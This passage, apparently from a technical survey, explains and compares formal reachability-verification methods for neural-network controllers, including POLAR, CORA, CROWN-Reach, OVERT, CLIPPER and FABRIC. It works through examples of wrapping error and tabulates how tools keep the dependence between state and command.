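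This method takes the whole loop, written as a hybrid system that switches between different sets of differential equations, and produces a sequence of Taylor models. The translation is exact, so error enters only when Flow\* integrates the equations. But each neuron adds a state variable, and each layer requires another integration. *Verisig* describes the approach as scalable to a large class of applications, though it also suggests developing a specialised solver for sigmoids. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021) say in *POLAR* that the approach does not scale beyond very small systems.

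Verisig 2.0 passes Taylor models through the network layer by layer, instead of representing the neurons with differential equations as Verisig does. It applies each layer's weights and biases to the polynomials exactly. It then approximates each activation function by its Taylor expansion around the centre of the neuron's input range and substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into that expansion. Like Verisig, it requires smooth activation functions.

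This takes much less computation than adding a state variable for every neuron, but the error intervals can grow quickly because each layer creates new errors and enlarges those from earlier layers. Verisig 2.0 uses shrink wrapping and changes of coordinates to limit this growth. According to Huang and colleagues, combining the Taylor models of successive layers often still causes overestimation.

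### Bernstein polynomials for individual neurons in POLAR

POLAR combines the layer-by-layer approach with Bernstein polynomials. It approximates individual neurons instead of the whole network. Because each activation function has only one input, a Bernstein polynomial of degree k needs only k + 1 values, however many state variables the plant has. The samples for the error bound lie along a line instead of filling a grid.

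For each layer, the algorithm does the following:

1. It applies the weights and biases to the Taylor models of the previous layer.
2. It computes a range for each neuron's input.
3. It approximates the activation function over that range by a polynomial plus an error interval.
4. It inserts the neuron's Taylor model into that polynomial and moves terms above a chosen degree into the error interval.

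The input is a Taylor model of the state, and the output is a Taylor model of the command in terms of the initial state. Error enters through the activation functions, the discarded terms, and the interval arithmetic in step 4. For smooth activation functions, POLAR can use either a Taylor or a Bernstein polynomial. Wang and colleagues note that the more accurate approximation of the activation function does not always give the smaller error after step 4, so POLAR-Express compares the results of the two polynomials after that step.

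POLAR-Express also has a more precise rule for ReLUs. The Bernstein polynomial p of a convex function never lies below the function, and for a ReLU the gap is largest at the kink, where it equals p(0). Lowering the polynomial by half that gap gives p(z) − p(0)/2, with an error of at most p(0)/2 in either direction. The rule requires no sampling. In one example with three state variables, POLAR-Express produced tighter sets than POLAR and took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 for POLAR.

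For z in [−1, 1] and degree 2, the polynomial is (z + 1)²/4, so the error is ±⅛. Raising the degree reduces the error only slowly, because polynomials can't follow the kink closely. Degree 3 gives no improvement, and degree 4 reduces the error to ±3/32.

This rule also works well for the two-neuron controller N(x) = ½ max(−x, 0) − ½ max(x, 0). The squared terms of the two neurons cancel, leaving −x/2 ± ⅛. With x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), the next state is x/2 ± ⅛, which lies in [−⅝, ⅝]. Affine bounds with the same slope had an error of ±¼ and gave [−¾, ¾]. Affine bounds with the best slope gave the exact next set, [−½, ½], but still had an error of ±¼. The polynomial model therefore gives a slightly larger set than the best-slope bounds after one step but retains more of the dependence on the initial state.

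The amount of computation POLAR needs depends heavily on the size of the polynomials. Each neuron has its own polynomial, and a polynomial of degree 4 has up to 15 terms with two variables, 70 with four, and 1,820 with twelve. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, POLAR-Express took 809 seconds for the network and 198 for the plant. Running the network calculation in 12 parallel threads reduced the network time to 317 seconds.

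Another disadvantage of Bernstein polynomials is that dropping their highest terms to reduce the degree can leave a large error. A lower-degree Bernstein polynomial usually has different coefficients throughout, whereas dropping the highest terms of a Taylor polynomial gives the correct Taylor polynomial of lower degree. An early version of *POLAR* gives this as the main reason its tool failed on one benchmark with sigmoid neurons. POLAR-Express later verified that benchmark.

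### Symbolic remainders

The error interval of a Taylor model is also called its remainder. In a network, remainders suffer from the wrapping effect even before they reach the plant. Suppose that the remainder entering a layer is a box with half-widths r, and that the linear parts of this layer and the next are the matrices M₁ and M₂. Each matrix combines the layer's weights with the slopes of its activation functions. Plain Taylor-model arithmetic encloses the result of the first layer in a box and passes that box to the second layer, so the half-widths become

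|M₂| |M₁| r.

A symbolic remainder postpones this step. The algorithm stores the original box together with the matrix that acts on it, and updates only the matrix at each layer. When it finally computes a box, the half-widths are

|M₂M₁| r.

If both matrices rotate the set by 45 degrees, the first formula doubles the half-widths of a square box and the second leaves them unchanged.

Each layer also creates new errors, so the algorithm stores one box per layer and multiplies the matrices of all stored boxes by the next layer's matrix. It still needs ordinary intervals for the nonlinear terms. The time spent updating the stored matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, and the widest layer determines their size. Most controllers in the benchmarks have two to four layers, so the extra computation should be modest.

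The early version of *POLAR* shows the effect on a network with two hidden layers of two sigmoid neurons each. With standard Taylor models, the remainders reached the order of 10²³ in the first hidden layer, although a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. Bernstein polynomials gave a final remainder of ±0.132, and symbolic remainders reduced it to ±0.069. The polynomial part of that final model varies by only about ±0.012, so most of the computed output range still comes from the remainder, which is not tied to the input variables. This is a difficult case because the input sets are wide and the inputs already have error intervals of at least ±0.1.

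POLAR-Express converts the stored remainders into one ordinary interval for each command only at the end of the network. Waiting until then prevents repeated boxing between layers, but the conversion removes the connection between the command's error and the state's error. In the one-variable example, the two contributions of ±0.011 and ±0.006 would still add up. Flow\* can also use symbolic remainders for the plant, which reduces wrapping from one integration step to the next. Dutta and colleagues used them this way in their tests.

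### Polynomial zonotopes in CORA

The toolbox CORA represents both the state and the command by polynomial zonotopes. Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, divide the weights of such a set into two groups. Dependent factors α can occur in several terms and in products or powers. Independent factors β occur only linearly, each with its own vector. A two-dimensional example from the paper is

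(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁,

where every factor ranges over [−1, 1]. The vectors are called generators. The terms with α resemble the polynomial part of a Taylor model, and those with β replace its error interval with a zonotope.

The network analysis again goes layer by layer. For each neuron, it computes the input range, fits a quadratic to the activation function, applies the quadratic to the polynomial zonotope, and adds the approximation error as a new independent term. For a ReLU on [−1, 1], the formula for the quadratic gives (z + 1)²/4, the same polynomial as in POLAR-Express. For sigmoid and tanh neurons, Kochdumper and colleagues fit the quadratic to ten sample points, which usually works better than a Taylor expansion.

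The algorithm then combines the state and the command into one set. Because it computed the command from the state, the same factors occur in both, so the algorithm aligns the matching generators instead of renaming the factors. CORA's plant analysis starts from this combined set and holds the command constant (du/dt = 0) during the control period.

The matching includes the independent factors. Suppose that in the one-variable example the state is 0.1α + 0.02β, where 0.02β is an earlier error. The controller's model gives the command −0.06α − 0.012β + 0.01β′, where β′ is its new error. The next state is

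(0.11 − 0.06)α + (0.022 − 0.012)β + 0.01β′ = 0.05α + 0.01β + 0.01β′.

The total error is 0.02. A plain Taylor model would add the magnitudes, giving 0.022 + 0.012 + 0.01 = 0.044. Kochdumper and colleagues say that replacing the error interval with a zonotope prevents the rapid growth seen in Taylor models, and this calculation shows one way it can do so.

The main drawback is that the number of generators grows quickly. Inserting h dependent generators into a quadratic function produces h + h(h + 1)/2 generators, so four become 14 after one layer, 119 after two and 7,259 after three. Many have identical factors and powers, and merging these leaves 14, 69 and 494. Products that contain an independent factor add further terms. The algorithm converts these into new independent terms, and this loses some precision.

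Kochdumper and colleagues therefore recommend order reduction for deep networks. Order reduction removes some generators, usually small ones, and encloses their contribution in a box with new independent factors. The command can then lose factors it shares with the state. If order reduction replaces −0.012β + 0.01β′ in the command above with 0.022β″, the state still contains β but the command does not. The next state is then 0.05α + 0.022β + 0.022β″, and its error is 0.044, as with the plain Taylor model. If −0.06α were also replaced, the result would be the same as in separate analysis.

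The link between the state and the command therefore depends on when the tool reduces each set. If it computes the command from the reduced state, both sets contain the same new factors. Reducing the combined set after joining is also safe for this control step, because every new factor applies to the whole set. If the tool instead reduces the state and the command separately after computing the command, their new factors are unrelated. Reduction inside the network affects only the terms it replaces, so keeping the largest generators preserves most of the link.

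Another option is to use linear functions for some layers, since they don't create products. Kochdumper and colleagues did this for a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which they analysed without a plant. They used quadratic functions in the first two layers and linear ones in the rest. They leave it to future work to choose automatically where to use each kind.

Wang and colleagues classify CORA as a tool that only bounds ranges, because the factors of a polynomial zonotope are not the variables of the initial state. One therefore cannot read directly from the set which initial state leads to which later state. The controller's corrections can still cancel part of the plant's motion without that information if the current state and the command share factors. In this respect, the algorithm by Kochdumper and colleagues is a form of joint analysis.

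### Linear network bounds with polynomial plant models in CROWN-Reach

Calculating with a polynomial for every neuron can be slow for large networks. A faster alternative is to use affine bounds for the network and Taylor models only for the plant. CROWN-Reach, from the developers of α,β-CROWN, does this. Its developers describe it in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), on an annual competition between such tools, but they have not yet published the full algorithm.

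CROWN-Reach first computes linear bounds on the commands with CROWN or with a version that adjusts the slopes of the ReLUs' linear lower bounds. It then combines these bounds symbolically with Flow\*'s Taylor models of the plant. The command therefore remains a function of the state, even though different programs analyse the network and the plant. If the resulting sets are too large, the tool splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel. It also searches for counterexamples by sampling.

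Affine bounds don't fit directly into a Taylor model, because the lower and upper bounds may have different slopes and a Taylor model has only one polynomial. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* solves this for a similar combination by requiring both bounds to have the same linear term, so that the command becomes Cx + d plus an error interval. For a ReLU whose input can take either sign, one way to do this is to make the lower line parallel to the upper one. In the two-neuron example, this fixes α at ½ and gives −x/2 ± ¼. The restriction is a disadvantage here, because α = 1 gave a tighter next set.

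According to the same paper, CROWN is preferable to passing linear Taylor models forwards through the network, because a forward calculation approximates each layer without accounting for how later layers will use the result, and the errors accumulate. CROWN works backwards from the output, so it takes the later layers into account. Higher-order Taylor models could be more precise than linear ones, but the paper describes them as too computationally demanding for this purpose.

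In this combination, error comes from the gap between the linear bounds and from any curvature in the network's input. When the state's Taylor model has quadratic terms, the method encloses them in an interval before running CROWN, so the command no longer depends on them explicitly. This matters little if the network is almost linear over the current set, as in the TORA example, but more if the set is large or crosses many kinks.

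Sasaki and colleagues report that CROWN-Reach's network analysis can run on graphics processors and scale to very large networks. The Taylor models of the plant run on ordinary processors, and their number of terms increases quickly with the number of state variables and the polynomial degree. Splitting also scales poorly with dimension, because halving every side of an n-dimensional box produces 2ⁿ pieces. The approach therefore suits large networks controlling plants with few state variables better than small networks controlling plants with many.

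## Joint analysis over several time steps

Joint analysis of a single step preserves the dependence of the command on the state, but enclosing the result in a box before the next step still causes wrapping. Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes reduce wrapping by storing the relations between state variables. Another approach still uses boxes but chains several copies of the closed loop into one calculation, so it boxes the state less often.

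The double integrator with halved gains shows how much this can help. Its closed-loop matrix is M = [0.9 0.75; −0.2 0.5]. The real loop shrinks the state by a factor of about 0.77 per step, but boxes computed one step at a time grow. Over two steps, one-step boxing multiplies the half-widths by |M|², while a single two-step calculation multiplies them by |M²|:

|M|² = [0.96 1.05; 0.28 0.4] and |M²| = [0.66 1.05; 0.28 0.1].

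The top left entry of M² is 0.81 − 0.15. Boxing after the first step removes the minus sign and turns this into 0.81 + 0.15. Less frequent boxing preserves more of these cancellations:

| Steps between boxes | Eventual growth from one box to the next | Average growth per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

Boxing every second step is already enough to stop the growth.

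### Concrete and symbolic reachability

Let g again be the closed-loop map, and let box(S) be the smallest upright box around a set S. Concrete reachability computes each set only from the one before it:

X̂(1) = box(g(X₀)), X̂(2) = box(g(X̂(1))).

Symbolic reachability computes the second set directly from the initial one:

X̂(2) = box({ g(g(x)) : x in X₀ }).

If the tool evaluates g exactly, the symbolic set is never larger than the concrete one, because X̂(1) contains all of g(X₀) and usually more. The same definition works for k steps, with k copies of g.

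Now let g turn the state by 45 degrees, starting from the square with corners at (±1, ±1). As in the earlier calculation, boxing after every turn widens the box by √2 each time. Composing the turns first gives very different half-widths:

| Turns | Concrete | Symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | 1 |

Eight turns make a full circle, so their composition is the identity and the symbolic box is the original square. After an odd number of turns, the symbolic box still contains unreachable corners, but they don't enlarge later boxes because the next calculation starts again from X₀.

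Longer jumps do not always give tighter bounds. Four jumps of two turns each also end with a half-width of 1, because each jump is a quarter turn, which causes no wrapping. Three jumps, of three, three and two turns, end with a half-width of 2.

Errors from approximating the network or the plant remain in symbolic reachability, but the calculation accounts for how the controller's later corrections reduce their effect. Suppose the double integrator's controller stays within ε of the linear rule with halved gains. In a symbolic calculation over any number of steps, these errors together change the bound on the position by less than 7ε. With boxing at every step, their effect grows without limit.

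### OVERT: several steps in one mixed-integer program

Chelsea Sidrane and others introduced OVERT in 2022 for discrete-time loops with nonlinear plants and ReLU controllers. OVERTVerify, the verification tool built on it, encodes the whole loop as a mixed-integer linear program. Sherlock solves the same type of problem, but only for the network.

To encode the plant, OVERT rewrites its equations as many functions of one variable, connected by further constraints, and encloses each function between two piecewise linear ones. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) explains that where the function is convex, straight lines between points on the curve form the upper bound and tangents form the lower bound. Where the function is concave, the roles reverse. OVERT places the points to minimise the area between the bounds and the curve. More pieces make the bounds tighter.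 For z² on an interval of length 2, a single line lies up to 1 above the curve, whereas two lines that meet in the middle lie at most ¼ above it.

The ReLU network needs no approximation. For a neuron with input x in [l, u], where l is negative and u is positive, the constraints on its output y are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz, with z equal to 0 or 1.

Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. CROWN instead bounds the function with two straight lines, which leave a gap around the kink.

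A one-step query finds the minimum and maximum of each state variable, which together form a box. A two-step query adds a second copy of all the constraints, with equations that set its input equal to the output of the first copy. The solver then minimises and maximises each state variable after the second step. Because it never boxes the intermediate state, every relation that the constraints describe carries over to the second step.

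Every copy adds 0–1 variables, which makes the query harder to solve. The OVERT paper therefore uses a hand-chosen mix of both kinds of query. A few long symbolic queries limit the wrapping, and faster one-step queries supply the sets between them. The start and end points of the long queries were chosen using data from earlier runs.

### Temporal refinement: choosing the length of each query

Sidrane and Tumova automate this choice with an algorithm that takes a time budget from the user and has two phases.

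In the search phase, every query starts from the initial set X₀. The first query covers one step, the second covers two, and so on. This produces tight sets early in the horizon, where an error would have the most time to compound. After each query, the algorithm estimates the time per step, t_est, from the slowest query so far. If the next query covers k + 1 steps of an n-step horizon, it should take about (k + 1)·t_est, and the remaining steps should take about (n − k − 1)·t_est. The total is n·t_est, and the search continues as long as this is below the remaining time budget.

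In the jump phase, each query starts from the last computed set and covers at most as many steps as the longest search query. The algorithm makes the jumps nearly equal in length, since a short last jump could make the final set loose. For example, if the search reaches step 6 of 20, jumps of six steps would leave a last jump of only two, so the algorithm uses jumps of five, five and four. If a query runs out of time during this phase, the following jumps become one step shorter.

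With an unlimited budget, the search phase covers the whole horizon and produces the tightest sets that the underlying method can compute. The worst-case cost is then very high. For a program with m decision variables per step, Sidrane and Tumova estimate it as

2^m + 2^(2m) + … + 2^(nm),

which is roughly 2^(nm). The assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of steps is therefore only a rule of thumb, and the algorithm can exceed its budget.

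Sidrane and Tumova tested the algorithm on a pendulum, TORA, and a car with two different controllers, using OVERT's encoding for each query. They measured error by adding up the volumes of the computed sets and dividing by the total volume of boxes around a million simulated states. The results for the car were:

| Controller | Method | Error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 |
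| 100 neurons | Queries chosen by hand | 4.90 | 400 |
| 100 neurons | Temporal refinement | 3.89 | 117 |
| 200 neurons | One step at a time | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| 200 neurons | Queries chosen by hand | 5.29 | 378 |
| 200 neurons | Temporal refinement | 4.43 | 131 |

The algorithm took 71% and 65% less time than the hand-chosen queries on the car, 24% less on TORA and 21% less on the pendulum, with similar or lower error. They summarise this as a saving of 20–70%. The comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, because they ran it with many budgets and selected runs that were faster than the hand-chosen queries and about as accurate. A user has to choose the budget in advance, and a larger one doesn't always give tighter sets.

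### OvertPoly: bounding each plant equation as a whole

OVERT's encoding is precise but slow, partly because it splits each equation into many small pieces. Akinwande and colleagues developed OvertPoly to keep functions of several variables whole. One such function is x₄ cos x₃, the rate at which the first position coordinate changes in the unicycle model, where x₄ is the speed and x₃ the heading.

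OvertPoly lays a grid over the possible values of x₃ and x₄ and stores a lower and an upper bound at each grid point. It then divides the grid into triangles, or their higher-dimensional counterparts, and interpolates the bounds linearly within each one. The region between the two resulting surfaces is a polyhedral enclosure that contains the function's entire graph.

The bounds at the grid points come from OVERT's bounds on the one-variable parts. To add two functions, OvertPoly adds their bounds at each grid point. For a product, the basic method computes an interval for each grid cell and gives each grid point the loosest bound of the adjacent cells. OvertPoly can also bound products with linear inequalities like those that α,β-CROWN applies to yz. On the first five steps of the unicycle benchmark, these inequalities reduced the final volume by 56% and increased the running time from 20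 to 24 seconds.

The mixed-integer program uses 0–1 variables to select the active triangle. OvertPoly also leaves out constraints that cannot affect a given state variable. On adaptive cruise control, where each equation involves only two or three of the six state variables, leaving them out reduced the running time from 186 to 12 seconds.

Akinwande and colleagues covered the full 50-step unicycle benchmark with five symbolic queries of ten steps each. OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERTVerify took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final set had about 60% more volume. In four dimensions, that makes its sides about 12% longer on average.

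The loss of precision grows with the length of the query. On a six-variable attitude-control problem, Akinwande and colleagues increased the query length from one step to 20. OVERTVerify's total computation time passed three hours at three steps, whereas OvertPoly's stayed below three hours even at 20. But at 20 steps, OVERTVerify's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller than OvertPoly's. A symbolic query avoids boxing, but its result still depends on how tightly each copy of the plant is bounded.

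The number of 0–1 variables does not fully determine the running time. On TORA, better ranges for the neurons' inputs reduced the number of ReLUs that needed such a variable from 126 to 53, but shortened the run by only about a tenth.

### CLIPPER: branch-and-bound on the unrolled loop

CLIPPER, the tool that verified TORA in 0.7 seconds, replaces the mixed-integer program with linear bounds like CROWN's, which a graphics processor can compute for many cases at once. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues unroll the loop over T steps into one graph. It contains T copies of the plant and the controller, connected by

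x(t+1) = x(t) + (F(x(t)) + B·N(x(t)) + e(t))·δ.

Here F describes the plant's own motion, e(t) is a bounded disturbance and δ is the length of a time step. A backward pass through this graph bounds x(T) by linear functions of the initial state and the disturbances. The cancellation that α,β-CROWN achieves within one step can therefore extend over several steps.

For a nonlinear plant term such as x₄ cos x₃, CLIPPER starts from OvertPoly's grid and encloses the whole term between two linear functions, whereas α,β-CROWN would bound the cosine and the product separately. Let U(p) be the upper bound stored at grid point p. For any slopes a, a·x + b is a valid upper bound if b is the largest value of U(p) − a·p over the grid. The lower bound works the same way with the smallest value. Because any slopes give valid bounds, CLIPPER can adjust them to tighten the result.

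A test on the unicycle compared these bounds with two versions that split each term into simpler operations. At step 15, CLIPPER's set had 3.3 times the volume, but its calculation took 12 seconds instead of 88. The idea is to accept looser bounds and spend the saved time on splitting.

#### Splitting states in the middle of the horizon

A small example shows what splitting can gain. Suppose that a plant equation contains x², that x lies in [−1, 1] at some step, and that the grid points are −1, 0 and 1. With horizontal lines, the method gives

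−¼ ≤ x² ≤ 1,

a gap of 1¼. If the analysis splits the range at 0, the bounds on the piece [0, 1] can become

x − ¼ ≤ x² ≤ x,

and the gap shrinks to ¼.

Network verifiers usually split the set of initial inputs, or fix whether a ReLU's input is positive or negative. CLIPPER can also split the state at any later step. For example, it can analyse trajectories with x₃(15) ≤ 2 separately from those with x₃(15) ≥ 2. This narrows the range of every plant term that uses x₃ at step 15, as well as the controller's input at that step. Splitting the initial set affects those ranges only indirectly.

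CLIPPER calculates how strongly the current bound depends on each state variable and neuron, and splits on the one with the largest effect. It normally splits at the midpoint, but for a plant term it moves the boundary to a nearby grid line if necessary. The two cases may then overlap, which is wasteful but safe, since together they still cover every trajectory.

#### Why each case needs new ranges

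Linear bounds on a plant term or a neuron are valid only over a known range, so CLIPPER needs a range for every state before its symbolic pass. A concrete pass computes these ranges as one box per step. Any excess size in the boxes affects the final bound only indirectly, by loosening the linear bounds on the plant and the controller.

After a split at step t\*, a bound may hold in only one of the cases. In the example, x² ≤ x holds on [0, 1] but is false at x = −½, so the analysis can't apply it to trajectories in the other case. Any later bound that relies on it is also valid only for trajectories that are in [0, 1] at step t\*.

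CLIPPER therefore restarts the concrete pass from each piece and computes new boxes for the remaining steps. The old boxes would still contain the trajectories, but they would be unnecessarily wide. If the loop halves x at each step, the piece [0, 1] becomes [0, ½] one step later, whereas the original range [−1, 1] becomes [−½, ½]. With a grid line at 0, the gap between the bounds on x² is 1/16 over the new range and 5/16 over the old one. After a new symbolic pass, CLIPPER checks each piece against the specification separately, and the proof succeeds only if every piece passes.

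This makes symbolic analysis computationally intensive, so CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default and switches to symbolic reachability only for the steps where the check fails.

#### What splitting later states contributes

Akinwande and colleagues compared their splitting rule with one that could split only the initial set. Both rules produced 96 pieces:

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time (seconds) | Final volume |
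|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial set only | 86 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | Any state | 108 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude control | Initial set only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude control | Any state | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |

Splitting later states reduced the volume of the final sets by factors of 1.4 and 1.7. These systems have four and six state variables, so the sides of the boxes became only 8–9% shorter on average. The runs also took 25% and 15% longer, and that time could have gone to more splits under the simpler rule. The evidence therefore favours splitting later states, but it comes from only two benchmarks and the effect is modest.

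There is no such evidence for splitting neurons, because CLIPPER never did so in any reported run. On the competition benchmarks, the controllers are small and most of the error comes from the plant. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, but only seven had inputs that could take either sign during the first concrete pass.

Splitting neurons might be worthwhile for larger networks. Akinwande and colleagues also tested CLIPPER on an emergency-braking system whose controller processes images. Earlier work had unrolled this system for up to three steps and left 3,868 of 10,000 regions of the state space undecided. CLIPPER and a simple argument about braking distances together settled 1,116 of them. Akinwande and colleagues expect that settling the rest will require splitting neurons as well as states.

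### FABRIC: meeting in the middle

Error accumulates over the horizon, so another way to limit it is to work from both ends. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the goal or the unsafe set.

With disturbances, the backward calculation depends on the property:

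- To prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, FABRIC needs every state from which some disturbance could lead into that set. The computed set must be an overapproximation.
- To prove that the system reaches a goal, it needs states from which every disturbance leads to the goal. Here the computed set must be an underapproximation, so that it contains no state that might miss the goal.

The system is safe if none of the forward sets touches the unsafe set and the last one also avoids all the backward sets. It reaches the goal if the last forward set lies entirely inside the backward set from the goal.

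The loop that halves x at each step starts in X₀ = [−1, 1], with unsafe states [1.2, 2] and a horizon of five steps. After three forward steps, the state lies in [−⅛, ⅛]. The states that reach the unsafe set in one step are [2.4, 4], and those that reach it in two are [4.8, 8]. None of these sets overlap, so the system is safe for all five steps.

FABRIC computes an overapproximated backward set using OvertPoly's constraints, but requires the next state to lie in the target. It then finds the smallest and largest possible values of each current state variable. A multi-step version again chains several copies of the loop.

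The analysis starts by assuming that the current state could be anywhere in the operating region, and bounds on the plant over such a large region are loose. An earlier method by Nicholas Rober and others narrows the region using assumed limits on the controller's outputs, but tight limits are often hard to find. FABRIC instead uses the computed box as the new region, bounds the plant again, and repeats this until the box hardly shrinks. Over five backward steps on the unicycle, FABRIC's boxes had about one fortieth the volume of those from Rober's method and took less time to compute. This is partly because Rober's method often reached the time limit.

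Underapproximations are harder to compute. The most successful of the three FABRIC methods samples states from the overapproximated set, keeps those that reach the target, and fits a box inside the region they span. States between the samples might not reach the target, so a forward analysis must confirm that the entire box does.

The benefit depends on how difficult the problem is. On the unicycle, FABRIC used 47 forward and three backward steps and proved either property 4–8 times faster than forward analysis alone. But one forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so it was only 2.2–3.7 times faster at proving both. On TORA, where forward analysis takes two or three seconds, FABRIC was about 3–5 times slower. On attitude control, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoiding the unsafe set but 1.2–1.5 times slower for reaching the goal. The user also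 has to choose F and B by hand.

### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

All the methods above eventually enclose the state in a box. Hybrid zonotopes can represent the sets of possible states exactly if both the controller and the plant consist of ReLUs and linear operations. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with extra vectors whose weights can only be −1 or 1, and with linear equations that connect the weights. Each choice of the two-valued weights selects one convex piece, so the whole set can be a union of many pieces. For example, one two-valued weight can switch between the two straight pieces of a ReLU's graph.

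*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* uses hybrid zonotopes to represent the set of all pairs (x(1), x(t)), where x(t) is the state that the loop reaches from x(1). Restricting x(1) to the initial set gives the exact forward set of states x(t), and restricting x(t) to a target set gives the exact backward set of states x(1). The pairs preserve the entire relation between the two states, so no error comes from wrapping or from losing the dependence of the command on the state.

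However, the exact representation grows with every step. Each ReLU whose input can take either sign adds one two-valued weight, four continuous weights and three equations. With ten such neurons per step, a 20-step horizon produces 200 two-valued weights and up to 2²⁰⁰ combinations of their values, although many of these may be impossible. Even finding the exact smallest box around such a set requires solving two mixed-integer programs per state variable. Much of the computation is therefore left until someone needs to know where the set lies.

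To limit this growth, the user can set a maximum number of two-valued weights. The algorithm then replaces the remaining ReLU graphs with the triangles that enclose them. For an input range [l, u], the triangle has area −lu/2, which is ½ for [−1, 1] and 0.05 for [−0.1, 1]. The algorithm ranks the neurons of all layers and time steps by this area and keeps the exact graphs of those with the largest triangles. Raising the limit never enlarges the computed set, and a high enough limit makes it exact again.

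In the paper, a recurrent neural network also models the plant. The sets are exact for that network, but a proof about the physical system would also need a bound on how much the system differs from the network.

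## Which published tools use which approach, and how they perform

Most of the methods described so far have been implemented, but papers that compare the tools group them inconsistently. A consistent way to group them is by whether the command, after the network analysis, is still written in terms of the variables that describe the state. Suppose the state is 0.1e, with e in [−1, 1]. If the command is −0.06e, the plant analysis can combine it with the state, and part of the range cancels. A command of 0.06e′ has the same range, but e′ is a new variable, so nothing cancels. The number of steps over which a tool keeps the shared variables also matters, since a tool that starts from a new box after every step can still have wrapping error.

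### What the command refers to in each tool

| Tool | Command after the network step | Same variables as the state? | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-guided interval method | Interval | No | – |
| Clavière and others | Result of a separate controller analysis | Apparently not | – |
| NNV, nonlinear plant | Set of commands passed to CORA | No | – |
| NNV, discrete linear plant | Star set | Possible | While both sets keep common weights |
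| Sherlock with Flow\*, range version | Interval | No | – |
| JuliaReach | Zonotope with its own variables | No | – |
| immrax, interconnection mode | One range per face of the box | Only the variable fixed on that face | One instant |
| immrax, interaction mode | Affine bounds in the state | Yes | One instant |
| ReachLP | Affine bounds in the state | Yes | One step |
| RINO | Affine form with the state's weights | Yes, except new errors | Across steps |
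| CORA | Polynomial zonotope with the state's factors | Yes | Until order reduction replaces the factors |
| Sherlock with Flow\*, polynomial version | Polynomial plus error interval | Yes, except the error interval | Across steps |
| ReachNN | Polynomial plus error interval | Yes, except the error interval | Across steps |
| Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express | Taylor model in the initial state | Yes, except the error interval | Across steps |
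| CROWN-Reach | Linear bounds combined with the plant's Taylor model | Yes, for the linear part | Across steps, through the Taylor model |
| OvertPoly | Constraints that contain the state | Yes | One step, or the length of a symbolic query |
| CLIPPER | Linear bounds | Yes | One step by default, several in a symbolic pass |

NNV needs two rows because it treats linear and nonlinear plants differently. It represents sets as star sets, each a centre plus weighted vectors whose weights must satisfy linear constraints. A network layer can transform the vectors and add constraints while keeping the same weights, so the commands can still be written in terms of the state's weights. For a linear plant, adding Ax and Bu weight by weight preserves this link between state and commands, while adding them as unrelated sets loses it. For continuous nonlinear plants, NNV passes the commands to CORA, both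 in the version that Wang and colleagues tested and in the one that Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) describe in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*.

Jafarpour and colleagues group the simulation-guided interval method with NNV because it also passes the network's full output range to the plant. Splitting the states into small boxes gives each box its own range, but the analysis still ignores how the output depends on the state within each box. *Safety verification of neural network controlled systems* (2021), by Arthur Clavière and others, pairs a guaranteed simulation of the plant with a separate analysis of the controller. This method also belongs in the group if the simulation receives only the possible commands and not how they depend on the state.

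### Why authors classify the same tools differently

Three groups of authors use three different criteria:

| Tool | Wang and colleagues | Jafarpour and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues | Does the command keep the state's variables? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | Range | Input-output | – | Not with nonlinear plants |
| JuliaReach | Range | Functional | – | No |
| RINO | Range | – | – | Yes |
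| CORA | Range | – | Joint | Yes |
| POLAR or POLAR-Express | Functional | Functional | Joint | Yes |
| immrax | – | – | Separate | Depends on the mode |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | Separate | Yes |

Wang and colleagues call a tool functional if it describes each later state as a function of the initial state, as POLAR-Express does. Cancellation requires only that the current state and the current command share variables. CORA and RINO meet this requirement despite their "range" label.

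Jafarpour and colleagues call a method functional if it composes function approximations of the network and the plant, and they put JuliaReach in this category. The algorithm that Schilling and colleagues published doesn't fit this description because its commands have their own variables, so the range label suits it better.

Akinwande and colleagues classify tools by the kind of set or function that each part uses. They classify CORA as joint because it uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the plant, and CROWN-Reach as separate because it bounds the network with CROWN and represents the plant by Taylor models. But CROWN-Reach combines the two symbolically, so the command remains a function of the state. Its developers had already described this step in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), the competition report that the CLIPPER paper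 cites for CROWN-Reach.

Separate software components can therefore keep the link, depending on what one passes to the other. Flow\* analysed the plant in both versions of the Sherlock experiment on TORA, but only the polynomial version kept the link. CORA keeps the link when it uses its own network analysis but loses it when NNV uses CORA to analyse the plant.

### The POLAR-Express comparison of 2023

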